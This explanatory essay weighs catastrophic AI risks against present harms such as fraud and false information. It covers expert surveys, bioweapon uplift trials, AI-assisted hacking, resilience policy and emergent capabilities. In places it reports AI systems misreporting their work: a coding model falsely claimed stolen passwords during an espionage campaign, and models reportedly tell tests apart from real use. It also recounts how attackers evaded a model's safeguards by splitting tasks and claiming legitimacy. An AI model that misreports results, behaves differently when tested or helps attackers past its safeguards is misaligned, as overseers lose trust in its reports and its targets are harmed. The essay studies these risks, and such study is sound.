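| 1% | $10 billion | Twice as large |
| 0.5% | $5 billion | Equal |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | One fifth as large |

A catastrophe is the worse harm in expectation only if its yearly chance is above 0.5%. Two people who agree on how bad both harms would be can still disagree about which is worse in expectation if one puts that chance at 1% and the other at 0.1%. Neither is likely to learn who was right by watching what happens, because even at 1% a year, the chance of getting through 20 years without a catastrophe is about 82%.

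A government should spend its money where the next dollar prevents the most loss, which may not be on the larger risk. Suppose it has $100 million to spend, and that spending it on fraud would prevent a tenth of the $5 billion loss, saving $500 million a year. To save as much in expectation, a programme to prevent the catastrophe would have to lower the catastrophe's yearly probability by 0.05 percentage points.

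If the chance is 1%, the programme has to remove a twentieth of the risk, bringing it down to 0.95%. If the chance is 0.1%, it has to remove half. That sounds optimistic for a poorly understood risk and a budget of $100 million, so in that case the money should probably go to fighting fraud.

But suppose the government has already spent heavily on fraud and the easy gains are gone, so that another $100 million would prevent only 1% of the loss, or $50 million a year. To match that, the catastrophe programme needs to lower the chance of catastrophe by only 0.005 percentage points. Even if the chance starts at 0.1%, removing a twentieth of the risk is enough. It can make sense to spend the next dollar on the smaller risk if few people have worked on it and cheap safeguards are still available. People who worry about catastrophe therefore put great weight on the claim that safety research gets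 little money.

The example's dollar figures don't show who loses the money, and poorer victims of fraud may suffer more from losing $500 than a rich company does from losing a million. The example also ignores measures that would reduce both losses, such as better computer security. And the method fails for human extinction. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, however silly the scenario. This is the worry in the BMJ article that extinction makes every other harm look trivial, and it is a good reason to ask for evidence about the probability before calculating an expected loss.

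### What if the probabilities are guesses?

Critics can reasonably say that nobody knows whether the right probability is 1%, 0.1% or something much smaller, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. With estimates that far apart, an expected-loss calculation can support almost any budget.

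Field also surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent with each other. Only about 10% of the people he contacted responded, though, so the results may not represent AI experts in general.

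One reply is that a government's spending implies an estimate of the risk even if it refuses to name a number. In the example above, if a dollar prevents the same share of either loss, a government that spends everything on fraud is acting as if the catastrophe had a yearly chance below 0.5%. It may have good reasons for that, but ignorance isn't one of them, because a government that doesn't know the chance can't rule out 1%.

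Bengio and colleagues have a more useful reply, which is to write policies that take effect automatically when AI systems reach certain capabilities. Strict requirements apply if progress is fast and relax if it slows. For instance, a law might require a developer to protect a model's weights against foreign intelligence services once the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Somebody who thinks this will never happen can still support the law, because they would expect it to require almost nothing of developers. Bengio and colleagues also want developers to show that their plans keep the risk acceptably low, which they note is easier for a model that can't do much.

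Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that current tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it doesn't. A model may fail a test but succeed with a slightly different prompt or better tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed.

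Bengio and colleagues therefore ask for large safety margins, so that the requirements apply well before a model reaches the dangerous level. How large the margin should be depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, so setting it still requires guessing at both. The reply justifies preparing for a catastrophe whose probability is unknown, but not spending any particular share of the budget on it.

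### What a panel of 272 experts believed

One response to the lack of data is to ask many experts and let them learn from each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did this with 272 people from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the participants, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence data collection, analysis or reporting.

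The experts considered 24 kinds of risk and rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, based on how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The levels ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Level 3 meant harm such as 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. Level 4 went up to a million deaths or $10 billion in losses. Level 5 meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly large damage to something like democracy or privacy.

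If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts put the average severity of dangerous capabilities at 3.49 out of 5, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks also scored 3.49, with a 21.0% chance. False information scored 3.44, but with a 12.8% chance. The averages are close because they include milder outcomes as well as catastrophes. The experts expected similar overall harm from false information and dangerous capabilities, but thought dangerous capabilities were more likely to end in catastrophe. Even that difference is considerably uncertain, since the 95% intervals overlap (16.9 to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9 to 18.1% for false information).

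The 12.8% is for "false information", which in this study means AI systems *inadvertently* generating or spreading falsehoods, such as a chatbot inventing a medical fact. Deliberate disinformation, such as fake news, has a separate category, "disinformation and influence", which is not on the study's list of the five most severe risks.

The experts were also asked to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, but slightly more experts chose disinformation and influence (22.1%) than dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Someone who wants to put deliberate fake news first could therefore cite this study too. The percentages show how many experts chose each risk, not how much harm it will do.

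Dangerous capabilities also overlap with misuse. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could plausibly be classified under either dangerous capabilities or weapons. The 21.5% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI systems will escape human control.

All of these numbers are beliefs, and no one has measured how often such catastrophes happen. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may worry more than other experts. Previous research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly, in one case as at least 800 million deaths.

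The estimates may also be too high. The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even assuming that governments and companies took practical steps to reduce it. All 24 may be that dangerous, but people who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may also be reluctant to leave the last box empty, which would raise all the estimates, especially for unlikely events.

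The results don't settle the budget question either. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year, if the chance stays constant. A catastrophe that cost $100 billion, the minimum for the top level of the financial scale, would then have an expected loss of $4.7 billion a year, slightly less than the hypothetical $5 billion for fraud and fake news. If it cost $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $47 billion a year. The answer therefore depends on the size of the loss, and the top level of the scale includes both amounts.

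The experts lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities to 12% when they assumed that practical, cost-effective measures were in place. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. A government would need to know both to compare the benefits of spending another dollar in each area.

### Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

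Biological weapons are the standard example of catastrophic misuse, and the evidence about them is mixed. Tests of knowledge look alarming. In one study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards. Anthropic, for example, had no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached a dangerous level of capability, but could not rule it out.

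Someone making a weapon needs more than answers to questions. They also have to obtain materials and equipment and carry out difficult procedures by hand. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than with their existing tools. They can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Most early studies found little or no effect, but they were small and soon out of date. A more recent study by Anthropic found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon.

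The best evidence against alarm is a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In it, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. On the main measure, completing the whole set of tasks, 5.2% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The AI models gave the novices no detectable advantage on that measure, even though models of that generation did well on written tests.

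The trial is reassuring about those models, but it can't rule out a fairly large effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to roughly four successes with AI and five without. By a rough calculation, numbers that small are compatible with anything from AI reducing the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. Developers have since released much stronger models. The trial also provides little evidence about people with laboratory training, who might gain more from the same advice. Researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes experts more efficient.

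Specialised biological models are a separate worry. Researchers have used one to generate a substantially new virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people. A survey of 375 AI tools for biology found that only 3% had any safeguards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that an international group of experts warned in 2026 that advanced AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, because it is getting better at tasks such as designing pathogens. The Hong trial suggests that lack of practical skill was still a serious barrier for novices in mid-2025.

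Some safeguards don't depend on settling the matter. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. Cleaner indoor air and better disease surveillance would help against natural outbreaks too. These measures take years to put in place, which fits the argument about lead time, and they would be useful even if no terrorist ever used a language model.

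### Hacking and espionage

Criminals and governments already use AI in real cyberattacks, so the evidence for this risk does not have to come from laboratory substitutes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* compares the evidence for different AI risks and reports many incidents of misuse and crime, rapid growth, and strong evidence for both cyberattacks and fraud.

Anthropic reported the best-known case in November 2025. The company said that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The attackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. To get round the safeguards, the attackers split the operation into tasks that looked innocent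 and told the model it was working for a legitimate security company.

This is clearly misuse, since the attackers chose the targets and the AI system helped them. It also closely matches the argument about released models, because Anthropic had trained the model to refuse such work and the attackers found a way round. But it wasn't a catastrophe, and Anthropic reported that Claude was less useful to the spies because it sometimes exaggerated its success, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The account comes from Anthropic, which sells both the tool and AI for defence, so independent evidence would be welcome.

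According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI has so far mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger. It is hard to say how much of any increase in attacks AI has caused, since companies may also have become better at detecting them. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses first. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, an ability that could help attackers as well as defenders.

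The models have improved since that report. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave its new model GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, the first time it had put any model at that level. Critical is a step above "High", which OpenAI uses for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

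The rating is a company's judgement of what its own model could do, not of how likely someone is to cause a catastrophe with it. OpenAI has an interest in making its products sound powerful, although it also loses money when a rating restricts how it can sell some of those abilities. People who put dangerous capabilities first think the system should work roughly this way, with a developer finding the ability before criminals use it and limiting access while others prepare. How long they have to prepare depends on how quickly competitors catch up. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. If that still holds, banks, hospitals and power companies have about that long to repair their systems.

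## The case against choosing between them

Banks and hospitals can repair their systems whether or not anyone restricts the AI models that might attack them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this kind of repair should be the main defence against AI risks in general. They doubt that AI will wipe out humanity, but they don't want policy to concentrate on fake news either. Other researchers reject the choice because they think harms like fake news could add up to a catastrophe.

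### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, sets out Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that it will change society over decades. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

A new model can be released overnight, but companies still have to build products with it and people have to change how they work. Electricity's benefits did not show up clearly in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, partly because factory owners had to redesign their factories around production lines. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.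 It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in testing but did not help it spot new cases.

Software engineering is a good test of the theory because AI has spread fastest there. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan said AI now writes most of the code, but the number of employed software engineers is still growing. People still have to decide what to build, check it and take responsibility for it.

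Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI mostly to amplify existing problems, such as inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press. Some of these problems could be catastrophic. In an October 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they agree with AI safety researchers that governments spend far too little on preparing for disasters. A 2019 report convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person per year. Since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations, most of which governments never carried out.

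They also think a cascade of failures could bring down essentially the whole internet for a long time, a risk Narayanan taught his students about before the recent advances in AI. They say even the claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet "deserves study". But they think warnings of human extinction, though sincere, are wrong, and they object to treating biological weapons as an "AI safety" problem for developers to solve by training models differently.

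In their 2025 paper, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, and illustrate this with the asteroid YR4. Early that year, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. No measurement can settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think misalignment is like the asteroid, because the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is.

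Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason to expect a low risk. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would then shut it down, long before anyone put it in charge of something important. This argument depends on early tests exposing the problem, which is less certain if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to detect it. The asteroid example gives little reason to wait, since a 2% chance of a collision is a good reason to take more measurements quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund more research on AI risks.

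### Defences outside the model

A model asked to write a persuasive email to an accountant can't distinguish a salesman from a thief, especially if the thief splits the work into innocent-looking requests, as the spies who used Claude Code did. A model strict enough to stop the thief would be useless to the salesman. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse harmful requests will never be the main defence against misuse.

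In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put the main defences "downstream", where the attack has to succeed. Against phishing, email filters can catch the message, browsers can block the fake website and employers can train staff to be suspicious. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to control dangerous materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They expect many of the same defences to work against a misaligned AI system, since it would have to break into the same computers a criminal would.

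"AI as Normal Technology" recommends a broader policy of resilience, which it defines as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. This includes protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring companies to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers. These measures would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. But the paper also recommends encouraging competition and the open release of models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools, and it acknowledges that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

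For this reason they think compromise is often impossible. For example, a government can't both publish a model's weights and keep them secret. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it also concentrates economic power and leaves many products dependent on the same model. A single flaw could then affect all of them, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

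### Sceptics who don't put fake news first

Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the pause letter in 2023 in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil. Their reply contrasts three speculative harms with three real ones, and lists both "Malicious disinformation campaigns" and existential risk as speculative.

They argued that disinformation is easy to produce but hard to distribute. They had seen no prominent cases of anyone using language models to spread it, although models good enough to write it had been publicly available for some time. They worried more about people trusting AI tools too much. The news site CNET, for example, was not trying to deceive anyone when it used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice, but it later found errors in 41 of them.

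So a sceptic about extinction doesn't have to put fake news first. Narayanan and Kapoor share much of Tayyar Madabushi's scepticism about existential risk, but in 2023 they called the harm he worries about most "speculative" too. Their evidence covered events up to March 2023, and evidence from later elections could overturn their conclusion. They have never dismissed damage to public knowledge altogether. Their 2025 paper lists "pollution of the information ecosystem", intended or not, among serious social risks.

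### Can resilience keep up?

The slow spread of AI is a reason to worry less about jobs, but not about crime. A hospital may take years to approve a new computer system, while someone who wants to attack the hospital can start using a new model the day it is released.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who argued that AI's emergent capabilities justify "extraordinary" regulation, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. They say their case on misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what governments do to help the defenders, and that it never depended on slow adoption.

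They also estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, and take this as a reason to build resilience quickly, since restrictions can't hold for long. A critic could draw a gloomier conclusion, because a few months isn't long enough to fix a hospital scanner whose manufacturer updates its software once a year.

Their reply draws on the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that find software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites, but people eventually made the network safer without restricting access to computers. The American government did try to restrict encryption software, which it feared would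 help criminals, but it later relented, and encryption made online banking possible. However, encryption is mostly a defensive tool, so its history is a weak guide to what would happen with a model that can design a pathogen.

A more serious difficulty is that resilience needs competent government. Lawmakers have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies have to act on the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American federal government isn't known for being good at this. The 11 pandemic panels, their best evidence that society underinvests in resilience, are also good evidence that it may continue to. In the Persuasion interview, Narayanan said that policymakers took well over a decade to respond to social media and need to react faster to AI.

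They would answer that strict control of AI also needs competent government, and probably more of it. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government might have to license models, ban open releases and perhaps stop researchers from moving abroad. But they accept that limiting access to an advanced model may help for a short time, and that testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare. OpenAI's decision to give only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra seems compatible with this, as long as somebody uses the time to secure the hospitals' computer systems.

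### How smaller harms might add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh rejects the choice because she thinks present harms could cause an existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she uses "decisive" for the usual scenario, in which a superintelligent system does something terrible and humanity never recovers. Her alternative is "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares it to climate change, where tiny emissions add up.

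Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040, in which several problems develop side by side. One path through it goes like this:

1. Propagandists use AI to make convincing fakes and messages tailored to each person, until rational public debate is nearly impossible.
2. Meanwhile, criminals take over internet-connected household devices and use them in larger and larger attacks. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and automated trading has made markets unstable.
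3. Attackers use AI to hit power grids on three continents at once.
4. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and people riot.
5. People who have stopped trusting public information believe divisive stories about the crisis, which makes it harder to restore order.
6. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

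The fake news in the first step does its worst damage in the fifth, when people need to cooperate and can't agree on what is happening. It doesn't kill anyone directly, and a regulator who counted only the votes a false story changed would miss this later damage.

The scenario's third step is weak because a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents is not the modest disturbance that Kasirzadeh says could set off the collapse once society is fragile enough. Such an attack would be a disaster even in a healthy society, and people who want to put dangerous capabilities first are already trying to prevent it. The example therefore shows more clearly how fake news could worsen a catastrophe than how ordinary harms could cause one.

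The final step is also doubtful. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered, so the pandemic is also evidence of resilience.

Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is realistic, and that researchers should build simulations and look for early warning signs. She leaves open how to measure the critical thresholds, so for now a government can't use her theory to judge whether society is close to collapse or could absorb ten times as much fake news.

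Narayanan and Kapoor use her idea in their October essay. Chatbots send fewer readers to news sites than search engines did, which speeds up the decline of journalism. Narayanan and Kapoor think people get used to this sort of decay because it is gradual. In the 2025 paper, however, they call such risks serious but unlikely to be existential. They also worry less than she does about attackers and more about companies pursuing profit.

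This difference affects policy. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor each sector and share data, as financial regulators do. That fits well with resilience. But she also wants central oversight of the most advanced AI, with measures like those used to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such measures would make society less safe.

### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

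Disagreements like this one don't have to block every policy. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people settle on a practical measure without agreeing on why it is right, because the matter is urgent and they are unlikely to resolve the deeper disagreement soon. Countries with very different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way.

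People can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it, and Stix and Maas call AI-enabled disinformation a "natural site" for such an agreement. One person might support a measure against disinformation to protect next year's election, and another because they think a society that can't agree on facts will handle advanced AI badly.

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) argued that it is a mistake to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected. A later paper developed this argument, using historical cases to show the benefits of unity. It describes how scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, while nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence over policy. These cases can't prove much, since many other things affected both outcomes.

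After the pause letter, *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people worried about AI's existing effects and people worried about more powerful systems. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) suggests separating the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. For instance, whether AI agents could shut down a power grid is a technical question, separate from the political question of whether talking about it helps AI companies. The answer to both could be yes.

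Some evidence suggests that the underlying disagreement is not mainly about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 82% of the pairs reached incompatible conclusions. The two sides differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but if the finding holds more widely, new evidence might eventually settle part of the dispute, and a temporary agreement would be useful until then.

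Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement has drawbacks. It can break down when circumstances change, and it may cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. It can also be too vague to have any effect. Everyone can agree that developers should "ensure responsible AI development", but a regulator needs something more specific to enforce, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

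An article in Lawfare makes a similar case for regulating the whole process of building AI, from design and training to changes after release. It argues that both present and future harms require oversight at each stage, and that many rules against present harms are useful first steps towards regulating more advanced systems.

### What should a regulator fund first?

A regulator with a fixed budget cannot tell from these arguments where to start. Recommending work on both problems is easy for people who don't have to fund it. Splitting a small budget in half may also leave both programmes too small to work.

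The obvious reply is to start with measures that reduce both kinds of harm, such as better computer security. Whether this is right depends on how much the measure helps with each. Suppose a regulator can afford only one of three programmes. The first would prevent $50 million of fraud a year. The second would reduce the expected loss from a catastrophe, but nobody knows by how much. The third would achieve three fifths of what each of the others does. With these invented figures, the expected savings per year are:

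| Programme | Catastrophe risk negligible | Catastrophe risk moderate | Catastrophe risk high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud only | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Catastrophe only | $0 | $50 million | $100 million |
| Both harms | $30 million | $60 million | $90 million |

The shared programme is best only in the middle column, but it is never more than $20 million behind the best choice, while each specialised programme could be $50 million behind. A regulator who does not know which column is correct therefore has a good reason to choose the shared programme.

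If the shared programme achieved only a third of each benefit, it would save about $17 million, $33 million or $50 million. The fraud programme would then do at least as well in every column, so a measure that helps a little with everything can easily waste money.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probability estimates for AI catastrophes, and recommend policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, even if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. The case for the shared programme rests on roughly the same reasoning. It works for hospital computer security, which is useful against criminals, hostile states and perhaps disobedient AI agents, but not for the open release of powerful models, where wrongly restricting release strengthens a few companies and wrongly allowing it puts a dangerous model permanently in public hands.

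## Do new capabilities appear without warning?

People who say that AI abilities appear without warning may mean that an ability jumps suddenly as models get larger, that progress is fast in calendar time, or that forecasters fail to predict an ability. Any of these can be true without the others. An ability could jump suddenly with model size but still take ten years to arrive, if developers needed that long to build a large enough model. A skill can also improve steadily for years and still surprise everybody because nobody tested for it.

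Wei and colleagues defined emergent capabilities as both sudden and unpredictable. Much of the scientific argument since has been about whether the sudden jumps are real.

### The original finding

Wei and colleagues collected published test results for several families of language models. On many tasks, scores stayed at chance even as the models grew ten or a hundred times larger, and then suddenly rose. In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of this research by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025).

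The last two sizes differ by a factor of thirteen, so the figures can't show whether the ability arrived all at once or over a range of sizes. The threshold also differed between model families. GPT-3 began to do arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² operations of training computation, and Google's LaMDA at about 10²³.

Another of their examples is a mistaken forecast about the Word in Context test, in which a model has to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, such as "bank" in one about money and one about a river. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers reasonably thought the model's basic design might be responsible and suggested trying a different one. Google later trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters and no such redesign, and it beat chance, so greater scale turned out to be enough.

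Wei and colleagues also noted that the charts may hide gradual improvement, because many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. When they measured the loss on six of the tasks, it improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they couldn't use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gives a mathematical argument for this suspicion. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same chance *p* of getting each token right, regardless of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then *p*¹⁰.

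| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The model gets steadily better from one row to the next. A researcher who counts wrong tokens will see this steady improvement, but one who counts only perfect answers will see almost nothing at first and then a steep rise. A short test makes the rise look even more abrupt. With 200 questions, a model in the first row has about an 82% chance of scoring zero, so the researcher may conclude that it lacks the ability completely.

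Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens in a real answer are not independent. A model that fails to carry a one in a long sum may well get the next digit wrong too. They use the formula as an approximation and test whether real models behave roughly as it predicts.

Researchers gave GPT-3 models of different sizes two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. When only perfect answers counted, the models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly as size increased. When the researchers instead scored the same answers by how many tokens needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with size. They also added more test questions and found that even the smallest models sometimes got a perfect answer.

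Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under one of two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives full marks if the model rates the correct option as most likely and zero otherwise. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers using the probabilities it gave to the options, the jumps in its scores disappeared.

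The researchers also produced a jump on purpose. They trained simple networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when they counted only the images with an error below some cutoff, the networks appeared to acquire the skill suddenly.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI presented the work as reassurance about the "emergent capabilities" mentioned in the pause letter. In its article, Schaeffer said that we could perhaps set that concern aside. The paper is more careful, stating that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

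Berti and colleagues object to the scoring that makes the jumps disappear. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. Under this scoring, an answer of 2724 has only one wrong token, but it is off by 7,000. They also point out that on some charts that supposedly show smooth progress, accuracy still rises from less than 10% to nearly 100% between one model and the next. The logarithmic vertical axis makes this increase look smaller.

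Both sides have a point, because they measure different things. Counting wrong tokens is a good way to find out whether a model is learning, but a poor basis for deciding whether to use it for a task such as accounting.

### When only complete success counts

Some harms are also all-or-nothing, or nearly so. A novice who gets nine of the ten stages of making a pathogen right may still have nothing dangerous. If so, the sudden rise in perfect answers reflects a real jump in danger, even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

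The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Suppose the steps are equally difficult and each succeeds or fails independently. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete the whole attack in about 3% of attempts (0.90³²). If its success rate per step rose by eight percentage points, to 98%, it would complete the attack in about 52% of attempts.

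In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

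AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released over eighteen months. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). None of the seven completed the attack, so someone who tracked only complete attacks would have seen no progress, while someone who tracked steps would have known that a complete attack was getting closer, but not in which month it would happen.

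Even knowing the average number of steps, the simple formula would have been too pessimistic about security. If each attempt ends at its first failure, an average of 16 steps corresponds to about 95% success per step, which implies that Opus 4.6 should have completed about a fifth of its attempts. It completed none. The average of 22 for Mythos Preview implies nearly half, and it managed 3 in 10. With only ten attempts each, luck could account for some of this, but the steps probably also get harder. In the earlier comparison, the best single run completed 22 steps, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The last ten steps would therefore take about eight hours, or roughly three times as long per step. (AISI's later estimate for the whole attack was 20 hours.)

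The results also depend on how much computation the tester uses. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59%, without requiring extra skill from the person running the model. The 16-step average for Opus 4.6 comes from a larger budget than the 9.8-step average. So a model may gain a new ability months after its release, when someone spends more on running it.

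AISI warns that its simulation is easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The test therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. A real attack can also partly succeed, since an intruder who gets halfway may already have found something worth stealing. The danger from a real model probably lies between what the average number of steps and the completion rate suggest.

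### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that some jumps are real, and other researchers have looked for them with smoother measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On four of twelve tasks, the models stayed near chance until their training loss fell below a certain level, and then improved quickly. For two of those tasks, both multiple-choice exams, the researchers found the same turning point when they measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

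Models of different sizes tended to do about equally well once they reached the same loss, so the researchers suggested defining emergence by loss instead of size. In their definition, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), an ability is emergent if models with higher loss don't have it and models with lower loss do.

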